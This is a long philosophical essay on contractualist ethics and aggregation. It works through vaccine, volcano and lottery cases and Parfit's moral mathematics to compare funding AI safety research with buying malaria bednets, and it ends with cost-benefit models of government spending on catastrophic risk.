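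Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can do a lot for a population but little for each person in it. If 300 million people each have a two-in-ten-million chance of dying of some disease, halving that risk prevents thirty deaths. But each person's risk falls by only one in ten million, which is the risk the average American takes on an average car trip, and Kelleher notes that people will make such a trip to buy a cupcake.

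### A vaccine and a pill

Francis describes a vaccine that would protect one hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease. It also gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

The disease is bad enough that every child has better prospects with the vaccine, so an ex ante theorist will vaccinate them all. An ex post theorist knows that the vaccine will almost certainly kill some children. Death is much worse for a child than the disease, so the ex post view seems to forbid the campaign.

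In a case from Curran, the ex ante and ex post views reverse their verdicts. Exactly one of a million people will die of a disease, and nobody can find out who. A pill would save that person, but everyone would have to take it, and it causes nausea. For each of them, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, there are a million claims against the pill and none for it. Ex post, one person has a claim to be saved from certain death, which is stronger than each of the million claims to avoid nausea when compared one at a time. John calls a measure like this an "absolute prevention paradox", because it is in nobody's interest beforehand but saves someone's life.

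| Case | Each person's prospects | Likely outcome | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | better with it | about 100 children die, the rest escape the disease | give it | withhold it |
| Pill | worse with it | one life saved, a million people nauseous | withhold it | give it |

The nausea need not be severe for the pill to do more harm than good. For someone with sixty years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life by about half an hour in expectation. If an hour of nausea is as bad as losing an hour of life, then an hour of it outweighs the pill's expected benefit to each person. A full aggregationist would withhold the pill too, since a million people would suffer 114 years of nausea in total to give one person sixty more years. The ex ante view and full aggregation agree here because, when everybody is in the same position, whatever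 is best for each person in expectation is also best in total. Policies that treat everyone alike are therefore a problem for the ex post view rather than the ex ante view.

Francis considers two ways for ex post theorists to respond to the vaccine. They can insist that the children's actual interests matter more than their prospects, and accept that we shouldn't vaccinate. Or they can say that people who expect to benefit from a package of benefits and risks would withdraw their objections to the risks. The second response is more attractive, but it undermines the ex post verdict about the pill, because everyone in that case, including the person who will die, would prefer not to take it and so would presumably withdraw their claims to it as well. Ex post theorists have less trouble with vaccines against fatal diseases, because if the disease would kill a thousand of the children, they can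 compare a thousand deaths with a hundred.

The ex ante verdict about the vaccine is less secure if chance doesn't decide who dies. Rüger imagines that doctors tested a million children and found that a vaccine won't work for a thousand of them because of their genes, but then lost the records. On Frick's view, the doctors may use this vaccine, although they would have to choose a different one if they still knew the names. Rüger can't see why losing the records should matter.

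Steuwer avoids this by discounting claims only for objective risk. But suppose the vaccine in Francis's example kills through a rare genetic reaction. A hundred children are then certain to die if we vaccinate them, and on Steuwer's view each of them has an undiscounted claim against the campaign. This makes the campaign about as hard to justify as it is on an ex post view. Steuwer's view also implies that we should distribute the nauseating pill if it is already determined who will fall ill.

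Even a justified vaccination campaign leaves about a hundred families bereaved. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism has difficulty explaining what we owe the victims of useful but risky practices. If the vaccine was the best choice for every child, given what anyone knew at the time, none of the victims seems to have a complaint that compensation could address.

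### Prevention at a patient's expense

Both cases leave out the conflict between a patient who needs treatment now and a healthy population. The ethicist Tony Hope, whose argument Kelleher discusses, defends prevention by imagining a trapped miner. The more people join the rescue party, the safer each of them is:

| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
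| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Anyone who has decided to help should want the largest rescue party, but that party will lose about ten people to save one. Hope thinks a health service does something similar when it spends more per year of life gained on dialysis than on statins, because it in effect volunteers its healthier members for the rescue.

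Kelleher replies that joining the rescue party increases a rescuer's risk, whereas a health service that doesn't pay for statins only leaves people with the risk they already had. Kelleher adds that many people could lower their cholesterol through diet and exercise, while a dying patient can't do anything, but gives this second point little weight, because many patients could have avoided their illness too and few people will make an effort for so small a benefit. The point has even less force for disasters, since people can't lower their risk from an eruption by changing their habits.

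The philosopher Norman Daniels treats the patient's claim as somewhat stronger, but suggests that the difference may matter only when both options would save the same number of lives. Brock and Wikler deny that the patient's claim is stronger at all, since somebody in the healthy population will be just as ill later on. Kelleher objects that the strength of a claim can't depend on what eventually happens. If a woman has a 99 percent chance of dying and we cure someone else's headache instead of treating her, we wrong her even if she survives.

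Kelleher grants that the patient has the strongest claim but doubts that we should compare claims in pairs when the alternative is a spread-out risk. Suppose a retreating army has left behind two automated firing squads. One will shoot its only prisoner. The other will shoot one of a thousand prisoners, chosen at random. We can stop only one squad. Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other, although the first prisoner's claim is a thousand times as strong as anyone else's. If the strongest claim doesn't take priority when the expected deaths are equal, it shouldn't take priority when prevention would save more people.

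The example is persuasive partly because the second squad is certain to kill somebody. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shooting all thousand prisoners and will otherwise shoot nobody. Each prisoner's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before. Many people would now stop the first squad, since the thousand will almost certainly survive anyway. Someone with that reaction can support statins and seatbelts, which prevent a fairly predictable number of separate deaths, and still object to spending money to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

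### The volcano

Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below it. An engineering project would remove the danger, but for the same money we could cure Donald, a patient in a faraway city who will otherwise die. The project saves five thousand lives in expectation, but each inhabitant's claim is worth only 0.0005 of a life. Because the inhabitants would all die together, their claims are equally weak ex ante and ex post. On either view, a contractualist who compares claims in pairs has to cure Donald.

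Curran believes governments are obliged to deal with risks like this, even if some people in great danger then go without help, and calls the verdict "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite". But protection would raise each inhabitant's chance of survival by one in 2,000, a thousand times as much as anyone gains from Arthur's research. Few of us would say a person must accept a one-in-2,000 risk of death to save a stranger, and a rescuer in Hope's party of a thousand who did so would be doing more than duty requires. The inhabitants' claims therefore seem to pass Curran's own sacrifice test. A partial aggregationist could avoid the verdict by adding these claims up and protecting the city, while still ignoring the claims in Arthur's case.

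This wouldn't help with much smaller risks, and a contractualist who never adds claims together couldn't use it. Curran instead offers two reasons for treating natural disasters differently from catastrophes in the far future.

### Many measures together

The first is that we can justify a whole programme of disaster measures even if we can't justify each measure on its own. In a case called Lottery, we can either save one life or take a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. If our ticket wins, 100,000 people who would have died will live. If N is 1,000, the ticket saves 100 lives in expectation. But it will almost certainly lose, so an ex post contractualist discounts each of the 100,000 claims by 99.9 percent and saves the one life.

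In Grand Lottery, we can either save X lives or take one ticket in each of X such lotteries. Each lottery stands for a measure that protects a different place. With enough lotteries, we can expect to win at least one. We then need to discount the claims of the people we would save so little that no single competing claim outweighs them.

Curran suggests that this happens as X approaches N, but the chance of winning is lower than that implies:

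chance of winning at least once = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^X

If we hold one ticket in each of a thousand lotteries, and each lottery has a thousand tickets, our chance of winning at least once is about 63 percent. It takes about three thousand such lotteries to reach 95 percent. A thousand tickets guarantee a win only if they are all for the same lottery, as when many measures protect one town from flooding.

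The argument works poorly for the volcano, because a government would need about six thousand equally good projects, in six thousand cities, to be 95 percent sure of saving at least one city, and each project would leave a patient like Donald to die. It works much better for common hazards. If fifty towns each have a 10 percent chance of a deadly flood in the coming decades, defending all of them is over 99 percent likely to save someone.

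Ex ante theorists can use the argument only when the measures repeatedly protect the same people, because defences elsewhere do nothing for a villager's own prospects. Removing a hundred separate 0.05 percent risks from one city would improve each inhabitant's chance of survival by almost five percentage points, several times the improvement a bednet gives a child in Ituri.

Even for ex post theorists, the result depends on how an official makes the decision. A minister who approves the entire flood programme at once may go ahead, but one who considers the towns one at a time, comparing each with a patient who will certainly die, must refuse every time. Curran accepts that an ex post theory can judge a group of actions differently from the individual actions in it, and that philosophers usually count this against such theories. This also raises the question of whether a useless project could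 become justified by joining a good programme.

A programme may also be far from certain to save lives. Curran considers one with a 70 percent chance, which we surely shouldn't dismiss out of hand. Each claim in its favour is worth 0.7 of a life, so strict pairwise comparison still favours one patient who is sure to die, however many people the programme would protect. Curran says that contractualists could accept this limitation, since they would still have justified the most obviously worthwhile programmes, or could allow partial aggregation. Partial aggregation is the far better answer, since claims this strong are plainly relevant. But a contractualist who allows it no longer needs a programme to be nearly certain to save lives, and so has less need of the argument about programmes.

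Curran doubts that longtermists can use the argument, because each of their projects changes the probabilities so little. If every project were like Arthur's research and they succeeded or failed independently, it would take about six million projects to be 95 percent sure of saving anyone. It would take far fewer if each had a larger effect.

### Unlikely disasters and unreliable remedies

Curran's second reason is that safety measures and work on the far future differ in why they are unlikely to save anyone. Engineers know how to design buildings that save lives in earthquakes, and a city can plan its evacuation before an eruption. These measures will probably save nobody this year, but only because the disaster probably won't happen. Work on the far future is unlikely to help anyone, however likely a catastrophe may be, because we lack control over the far future.

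In one hypothetical city, there is a one-in-2,000 chance of a volcanic eruption, and the evacuation plan is sure to work. In another, an eruption is certain, and the plan has a one-in-2,000 chance of working. Each plan raises every resident's chance of survival by the same amount. An ex ante theorist therefore has no reason to treat the plans differently, and neither does an ex post theorist who discounts claims by how much difference a plan makes.

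Curran relies on what happens over a longer period. If the first city faces its risk every year, its plan becomes more likely to save people the longer it stays in place. If the second city's plan depends on a mistaken theory of how lava flows, keeping it for longer won't help. This difference is real, but the chance that the first city will need its plan grows slowly, from about 2.5 percent over fifty years to 63 percent over about two thousand. The city has to pay to maintain the plan all that time, and could spend the money on patients instead. The second argument then becomes a version of the first, with one city's repeated spending in place of projects in many cities.

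Curran admits that it is a "peculiar result" for contractualism to favour some long-term projects in this way. This result also doesn't separate natural disasters from existential risks. A reliable way to deflect asteroids would resemble the evacuation plan, because it would work when we needed it and we would hardly ever need it. Yet Rethink Priorities thinks contractualists should rank asteroid defence below bednets.

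Later in the chapter, Curran says an advantage of the ex post view is that it rules out work on risks that are already very low. This protects us from "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of preventing something unimaginably bad takes priority over everything else. But the volcano's risk is low too. A contractualist who wants to protect the city and ignore the mugger has to say how low a risk must be before we can ignore it, or explain why we may consider thousands of years of eruptions but not thousands of years of muggings. The best explanation may be that we have good evidence about volcanoes and none about the mugger's threats.

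### Climate change and war

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked Bob Fischer how a society of contractualists could cooperate on climate change or preventing war between great powers, given that each person makes so little difference. Fischer answered that the question is what we owe people compared with the alternatives. He found it "a lot more plausible" that we don't owe it to anyone to work on climate change when that work is compared with the needs of starving children.

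The commenter thought this bizarre because it would mean that climate scientists should all leave their jobs to earn money for the Against Malaria Foundation. Another pointed out that the charity can use only so much money, since everyone who needed a bednet would soon have one if even a tenth of the richest tenth of humanity gave significantly. But the same person thought contractualists would then have to spend almost unlimited amounts on single identifiable victims before turning to any large-scale problem. This second version of the objection is stronger, because there will always be someone whose life a sufficiently expensive treatment could save.

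Fischer's answer doesn't cover people who cause the harm themselves. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, observe that one person's flight does minimal damage to the climate, while letting very many people fly does massive damage. They conclude that contractualists who believe in a duty to reduce one's carbon footprint must assess what people do in general. That gives contractualists a reason to restrict emissions, but it doesn't settle whether they should pay for research on climate change or for a patient's treatment.

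### Contractualism in a pandemic

John and Curran mainly discuss COVID-19 lockdowns and argue that governments should not rely on cost-benefit analysis to justify them. In their example, a representative of the Costa coffee chain tells the prime minister's office that the total annoyance of people who miss their daily coffee tips the balance against a lockdown. They think this annoyance is irrelevant when lives are at stake, but that children's loss of schooling is relevant.

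They start from a strict lockdown for everybody because, on their account, anyone who might spread a deadly virus threatens others, who are permitted to protect themselves. They then ask which groups have strong enough complaints to justify an exception. Schoolchildren may have such a complaint, because they lose a great deal under lockdown and the virus poses little danger to them. If their complaint against staying at home is stronger than anyone's complaint against reopening schools, the schools should reopen.

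This gives contractualists a way to defend severe measures against a pandemic that has already begun, but it is less useful for defending preparations for one that may never come. A government that buys protective equipment for a future pandemic is mostly helping people whom it hasn't put in danger, so it faces the same choice as in the case of the volcano and Donald.

John and Curran measure complaints about a lockdown ex ante and add up the relevant ones. Suppose lifting the lockdown would give a million elderly people complaints of strength 0.4, and keeping it would give half a million potential cancer patients complaints of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should stay. But if the lockdown instead delays diagnosis for a very large number of people at low risk of cancer, John and Curran suggest that these small risks may be irrelevant. If it added a one-in-10,000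 risk of death for each of five million people, about five hundred of them would die, and a government that followed this advice may leave all of those deaths out of its decision.

The risk that one young person imposes by going to the pub is also tiny, while the restriction on that person is severe. John and Curran concede that there is "a mystery here", but reply that every theory has to explain such duties and that contractualists should assess the policy for people in general. But if contractualists may consider the combined effect of many pub visits, they need a reason not to consider the combined effect of many delayed diagnoses.

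Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, agrees with them about cost-benefit analysis but thinks they leave out an important part of Scanlon's theory, his account of the value of choice. This account is meant to explain when a state may stop people making choices that harm themselves or others. Kugelberg warns that without it, opponents of lockdowns could misuse contractualism to defend mistaken policies.

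## Whether to judge one donation or the AI safety field as a whole

If contractualists may consider the combined effect of many visits to the pub, perhaps they may also consider that of many donations. This can reverse the verdict on AI safety. Suppose that $10 billion of spending on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Every living person's chance of being saved then rises by one percentage point, slightly more than the 0.8 points that a child in Ituri gains from a bednet.

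Now suppose that one donor gives $5,000 of this money, and that we credit the gift with a proportional share of the result:

- each person's gain: $5,000 / $10,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 0.000000005
- expected lives saved: 8,000,000,000 × 0.000000005 = 40

The gift saves forty lives in expectation, whereas $5,000 worth of nets saves about one. But it raises each person's chance of survival by only five in a billion, less than a millionth of what the child gains from a net. An ex ante theorist who compares claims in pairs will therefore prefer nets when judging the gift, but will prefer AI safety when judging the whole field.

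These inputs are only illustrative, and *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) uses much lower ones. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper, $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction from AI by at least one in 100,000, the figure Greaves and MacAskill also gave. At that rate, a gift of $10,000 saves 0.8 of a life among the eight billion people now alive, and the same gift to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives. But the one-in-100,000 figure assumes that AI has only a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction in the next century and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk.

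The *Summary* gives 5 percent as the median expert estimate of the risk. If each additional billion dollars removes a hundredth of the remaining risk, $10 billion lowers each person's risk by about 0.48 percentage points, roughly as much as a net does for a child in Nigeria. If the initial risk is 10 percent, the reduction is about 0.96 points. Assuming that the whole field lowers each person's risk by one percentage point is therefore not absurdly optimistic, but it depends on a guess about how much risk a billion dollars removes.

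### Parfit on small contributions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes five mistakes in "moral mathematics", several of which lead people to dismiss small contributions. One is to ignore very small chances. If a nuclear reactor has a thousand components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day and causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster within a year is about 31 percent, even though an engineer might think the risk from any one component too small to worry about.

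Parfit thinks we should take tiny chances seriously when they affect very many people or when we run them very many times. Critics of aggregation can reject the first reason because it requires adding up benefits to different people, but the second reason doesn't require this. The same people live beside Parfit's nuclear reactor every day, and the risks from all its components add up within each of their lives. Donations to AI safety add up in the same way. Two million gifts of $5,000 all protect the same people, and together they lower each person's risk by the full percentage point.

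In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. Parfit concludes that all the altruists should contribute if they know that enough others will, because together they greatly relieve the men's thirst. No altruist gives one man a whole pint, just as a $5,000 gift doesn't save forty particular people.

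But nobody else needs the altruists' water, whereas a donor to AI safety could have bought nets. Suppose there are only 500 men in the desert, and each altruist passes a different thirsty man on the way to the cart. If the altruists consider their pints one at a time, each will give the man by the road a whole pint rather than give each man in the desert a five-hundredth of one. If they consider what they can do together, they can give either two pints to each man in the desert or one to each man by the road. Provided a second pint does a man as much good as the first, the men in the desert then have the stronger claims. We reach opposite verdicts even though we never add different people's claims together.

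An altruist who stops to help the man by the road is hard to blame. Parfit's example shows that tiny contributions can matter, but not that they should come before a much larger benefit to someone else.

Parfit also warns against crediting people with a share of what their group achieves. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, each person's share is twenty lives. But the miners didn't need the fifth person's help, and that person could have saved ten other people instead. In a second case, all four people are needed, and one of them could leave to save fifty others. That person's share is only twenty-five lives, but if they left, all hundred miners would die. The right choice in both cases depends on how many people would live if the person acted differently.

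A proportional share of the field's success is therefore only a rough guess at what the $5,000 gift achieves. The gift may achieve far less if the best projects already have enough money, or far more if it lets a crucial project go ahead. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that the methods effective altruists use to assess charities rely on an often false assumption about the size of the benefits.

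### Principles for everyone

Contractualists have their own reason to look beyond a single donation. The principles in Scanlon's test are meant "for the general regulation of behaviour", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so we have to ask what would happen if people generally followed them.

Scanlon gives what he calls "intrapersonal aggregation" as one reason for this. An act of pollution might shorten your life by less than a minute, which hardly seems worth complaining about. But if a million people each take a minute from your life, you lose almost two years. You can object to a principle that permits all of them to pollute, without adding anyone else's losses to your own.

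A principle that allowed every donor to ignore AI safety would likewise deprive each of us of a one-in-100 chance of being saved, but one that required every donor to fund AI safety instead of nets would deprive children in Ituri of nearly as much. Donors as a whole can fund both, since the $276 million grant that should bring nets to nearly every household in the Congo is less than 3 percent of $10 billion. A principle that everyone followed could require them to pay for the nets first and then fund AI safety, and it is hard to see who could reasonably reject that. It gives less guidance to a donor when other donors aren't following it.

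Scanlon now thinks that he overlooked the role of social norms in his earlier discussion of such cases. One person's emissions do trivial harm, but they are wrong if they violate an established and reasonable norm that protects us from climate change. Where no such norm exists, people should help to establish one, for example by saying publicly that it is needed and that they are willing to comply. Quietly doing what the norm would require isn't enough. Scanlon leaves open how much effort and sacrifice this takes.

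No established norm requires donors to fund AI safety. If we extend Scanlon's suggestion to donors, they may have a duty to support regulation or campaign for public funding, but a private gift of $5,000 would not fulfil that duty. Speaking up for a norm costs little money, so a donor could do this and still spend the $5,000 on nets.

### What one donor controls

Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, objects to assessing principles for general adoption. Legislators can consider what would happen if everyone followed a rule because they can enforce it, but someone deciding how to treat another person has no such power. Murphy thinks that if nobody else is going to follow a principle, the good it would do if everyone followed it is irrelevant to whether this person's act is justified. A justification has to cover only "cases like this in circumstances like these". Sheinman (2011), in *Act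 and Principle Contractualism*, also argues that contractualists should ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the act itself.

On this approach, the donor must justify this particular choice to the parents of a child without a net. The donor might tell them that the gift is part of an effort that gives their child a one-in-100 chance of escaping extinction. They could reply that their child would have had practically the same chance without the $5,000, and that the money could have put about 160 children under nets.

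The parents are right about any single donor. But if all two million donors accept this reply, the field has no money, and everyone loses the one-in-100 chance. Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid heading for Earth. We can launch many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to work. If we ignore every defence that probably won't make a difference, we launch none, even though launching them all would almost certainly save us. Kosonen concludes that, plausibly, we should take other people's decisions into account and ask whether all of us together have a reasonable chance of success.

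A commenter on the *Summary* replies that donors can't choose what everyone else does, so they should compare only the options they have. The commenter considers an exception based on evidential decision theory, under which people should treat their choices as evidence about what others will do. If donors who reason alike tend to choose alike, one donor's choice may be evidence about many gifts. The commenter doubts that this makes enough difference unless we also count similar people across an enormous multiverse.

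Philosophers also disagree about Parfit's claim that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson argues that consequentialists needn't accept this claim. Eggleston accepts it, but thinks it commits Parfit to the view that merely taking part can matter morally. That view would help defend a gift that makes no difference to the field's success, but it would hardly satisfy the parents, whose child needs a net more than the donor needs to take part.

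### Programmes and useless projects

Curran doubts that the Grand Lottery argument for judging disaster measures together extends to catastrophic risks, because a large enough programme couldn't be carried out in practice. Curran adds in a footnote that the projects in such a programme may share assumptions and models, so their chances of success aren't fully independent. If a hundred AI safety projects all rely on the same mistaken idea, funding the hundredth won't help much.

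This is a good objection if AI safety consists of projects like Arthur's, each with a one-in-two-million chance of saving anyone. It also holds if the total risk from AI is 0.1 percent, because even a perfect programme could give each person at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being saved. But if slowing AI development would lower the risk of extinction from 50 percent to 30 percent, one programme, rather than millions of projects, would have a 20 percent chance of saving everybody.

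Another problem is that no programme can be more likely to save people from a catastrophe than the catastrophe is to happen. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing us all, even perfect safety work has a 90 percent chance of saving nobody. Ex post theorists would need partial aggregation to put this work ahead of saving one dying patient, as they would for Curran's programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives.

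For the same reason, judging the field as a whole helps the case for AI safety less on the ex post view than on the ex ante view. The $10 billion field has a one-in-100 chance of saving anyone, so ex post theorists discount each person's claim to it by 99 percent. They hardly discount claims to a big bednet campaign, so those claims are still stronger in pairwise comparisons.

Curran also worries that judging a programme only as a whole could justify useless projects within it. Suppose a flood programme will save ten thousand people, and an official adds a worthless project that costs $5 million. The same money would have saved about a thousand children if spent on bed nets. If we judge only the enlarged programme, we will approve the worthless project with the rest, because the programme still saves ten thousand people and their claims outnumber those of the thousand children.

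The obvious remedy is to compare the programme with and without each part, as Parfit does with the fifth person on the platform. This lets contractualists exclude a useless AI project without adding up different people's claims, because spending its budget on a better AI project would improve everybody's chances. Comparing a useful AI project with nets is harder. Without the donor's $5,000, each person's chance of survival is lower by only five in a billion. A contractualist who ignores such small differences has to treat the gift much like the useless project. Adding up the differences across people would distinguish them, since the gift saves forty expected lives and the useless project saves none.

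### A whole bednet programme

We should judge aid and AI safety by the same unit, whether that is one donation or the whole field. As the AI safety field grows, each person benefits more, because every donation protects the same people. When a bed net campaign grows, it mostly reaches more children, and the benefit to each child stays about the same.

A programme that keeps replacing worn-out nets is different, because it protects the same child for longer. Using GiveWell's estimates for Ituri, five years of protection from birth would lower a child's risk of death by about:

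0.011 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.0275

This is 2.75 percentage points, almost three times what each person gains from the illustrative AI safety field.

| Unit judged | Each person's gain from AI safety | Gain from nets for a child in Ituri |
|---|---|---|
| A $5,000 gift | 0.0000005 percentage points | 0.83 percentage points |
| The $10 billion field, or one net campaign | 1 percentage point | 0.83 percentage points |
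| The $10 billion field, or nets until age five | 1 percentage point | 2.75 percentage points |

If we instead spread the benefit of a $5,000 gift for malaria nets over 50 million possible recipients, each still gains four times as much as anyone gains from the same gift to AI safety. So AI safety wins in pairwise comparisons only if we compare the whole field with a short period of protection from malaria.

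Donors also couldn't usefully spend as much on nets as on the AI safety field. At $6 each, $10 billion would buy about 1.7 billion nets, enough to cover more than three billion people, many of whom face little or no risk of malaria. Long before donors gave that much, they would have filled the charity's funding gap, the shortfall between what it could usefully spend and what it has.

Budolfson and Spears explain why this matters for a single gift. The good that an extra dollar does is the product of three factors:

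good per dollar donated = good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × extra budget per dollar donated

They call the danger that one of these factors is zero the "hidden zero problem". A charity may do excellent work with its budget, but if another funder would have covered the shortfall anyway, a donation may add nothing to that budget. The donor is then like the fifth person on the platform. A child who will get a net either way gains nothing from the gift and so has no claim to it on the ex ante view, however much the net helps.

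Once donors have filled the funding gap in Ituri, the comparison has to be with whatever a charity would do next, which might be a campaign in a place with less malaria, where each child gains less. A donation to AI safety can also add nothing to the project it funds, if a large foundation would have paid for it anyway. In both cases, the small donor's effect depends on what the other funder does with the money it saves.

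### Funders who make up much of a field

If a government pays for the entire $10 billion programme, judging its own act is the same as judging the field. It raises each person's chance of survival by one percentage point. A foundation that pays for a fifth of the field raises that chance by 0.2 points, if we credit it with a proportional share. This is about a quarter of what one net does for a child in Ituri. If we compare claims in pairs, a funder would have to spend about $8.25 billion to match the net.

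So an ordinary donor should buy nets while a rich government should fund AI safety, although a dollar does as much good in either budget. This difference makes some sense, because only the government can give anyone a substantial benefit by funding AI safety alone. But a foundation could divide $2 billion into 400,000 grants of $5,000, and surely its obligations don't depend on how many grants it makes, so it should at least judge its budget as a whole.

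Small donors could also pool their money. If two million of them gave $5,000 each to a common fund, its manager could justify spending the $10 billion on AI safety, even though no donor acting alone could justify giving $5,000 to AI safety. Parfit thinks people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and whether they could persuade the others to join them. Large funders are much better placed to persuade others than someone with $5,000.

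Partial aggregation makes the size of the budget matter even more. Suppose we count claims up to 120 times weaker than a child's claim to a net, the same ratio that let nets come before Mary's billion-dollar cure. At the illustrative rate, a $70 million grant to AI safety gives each person a claim about 118 times weaker than the child's. These claims count, and they add up to 560,000 expected lives saved, compared with about 17,000 if the money bought nets. With a $60 million grant, each claim is about 138 times weaker, which is too weak to count. The funder should then buy nets, even though the grant to AI safety would save 480,000 lives in expectation. Two foundations with $60 million each would therefore have to buy nets unless they merged, in which case they would have to fund AI safety.

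## The cost-benefit case that counts only people now alive

A government that pays for a whole safety programme can noticeably improve each citizen's chances of survival, which an ordinary donor can't do. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to assess safety regulations.

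### The price of a small risk

Economists estimate what people will pay to make death slightly less likely, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life in expectation. This sum is the value of a statistical life, which is different from the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

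At $10 million, cutting one person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth:

0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

For 330 million Americans, the total is $3.3 trillion.

Multiplying by the population is full aggregation, and without some restriction it raises the problem in Curran's driverless train case again. If an hour is worth $20 to each passenger, delaying more than 500,000 passengers by an hour costs over $10 million, so a bystander who went by these prices would let the train kill the man on the track. Shulman and Thornley apply the figure only to small risks that many people share.

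### A $400 billion programme

To estimate the danger, Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is:

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.17

If the risk of such a catastrophe is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent per decade. Only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people count, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one happened. The average American's risk of dying this way in the next ten years is then about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

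Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value this reduction in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
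2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 percent a year, as if the whole benefit came after ten years, reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if we count only them. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

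The reduction in risk is the least certain number. They defend it by asking us to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That restates the estimate more vividly but gives no evidence for it. Still, to achieve this reduction, the programme would have to remove only about a twentieth of the decade's risk.

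It is also an estimate for the whole programme, and AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pass the test if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate is a reduction of one in 100,000 for each billion dollars, which for $10 billion would be more than six times the reduction needed.

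The argument doesn't support everything longtermists want, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because these would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them for moral reasons. If that were $5 a year per American, it would raise $1.65 billion a year. They also expect each further measure to achieve less. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers the total to 0.5 percent, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

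### Economic models of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the average American's annual income. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how much of the risk the spending removes.

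In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. They care only about their own lives. The initial risk is 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years' worth of GDP spent)

Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, that amount falls to 8.3 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, says Jones recommends at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

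The 15.8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. This lowers that person's risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures the value of life against one year's consumption, although the spending lasts ten years, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. The simulations use the same equation. If we correct for this, the best choice at a 1 percent risk is to spend nothing, since even spending a whole year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would buy each person a reduction worth only $25,000. At a 10 percent risk, which some AI researchers now consider realistic, the best choice is again to spend 15.8 percent.

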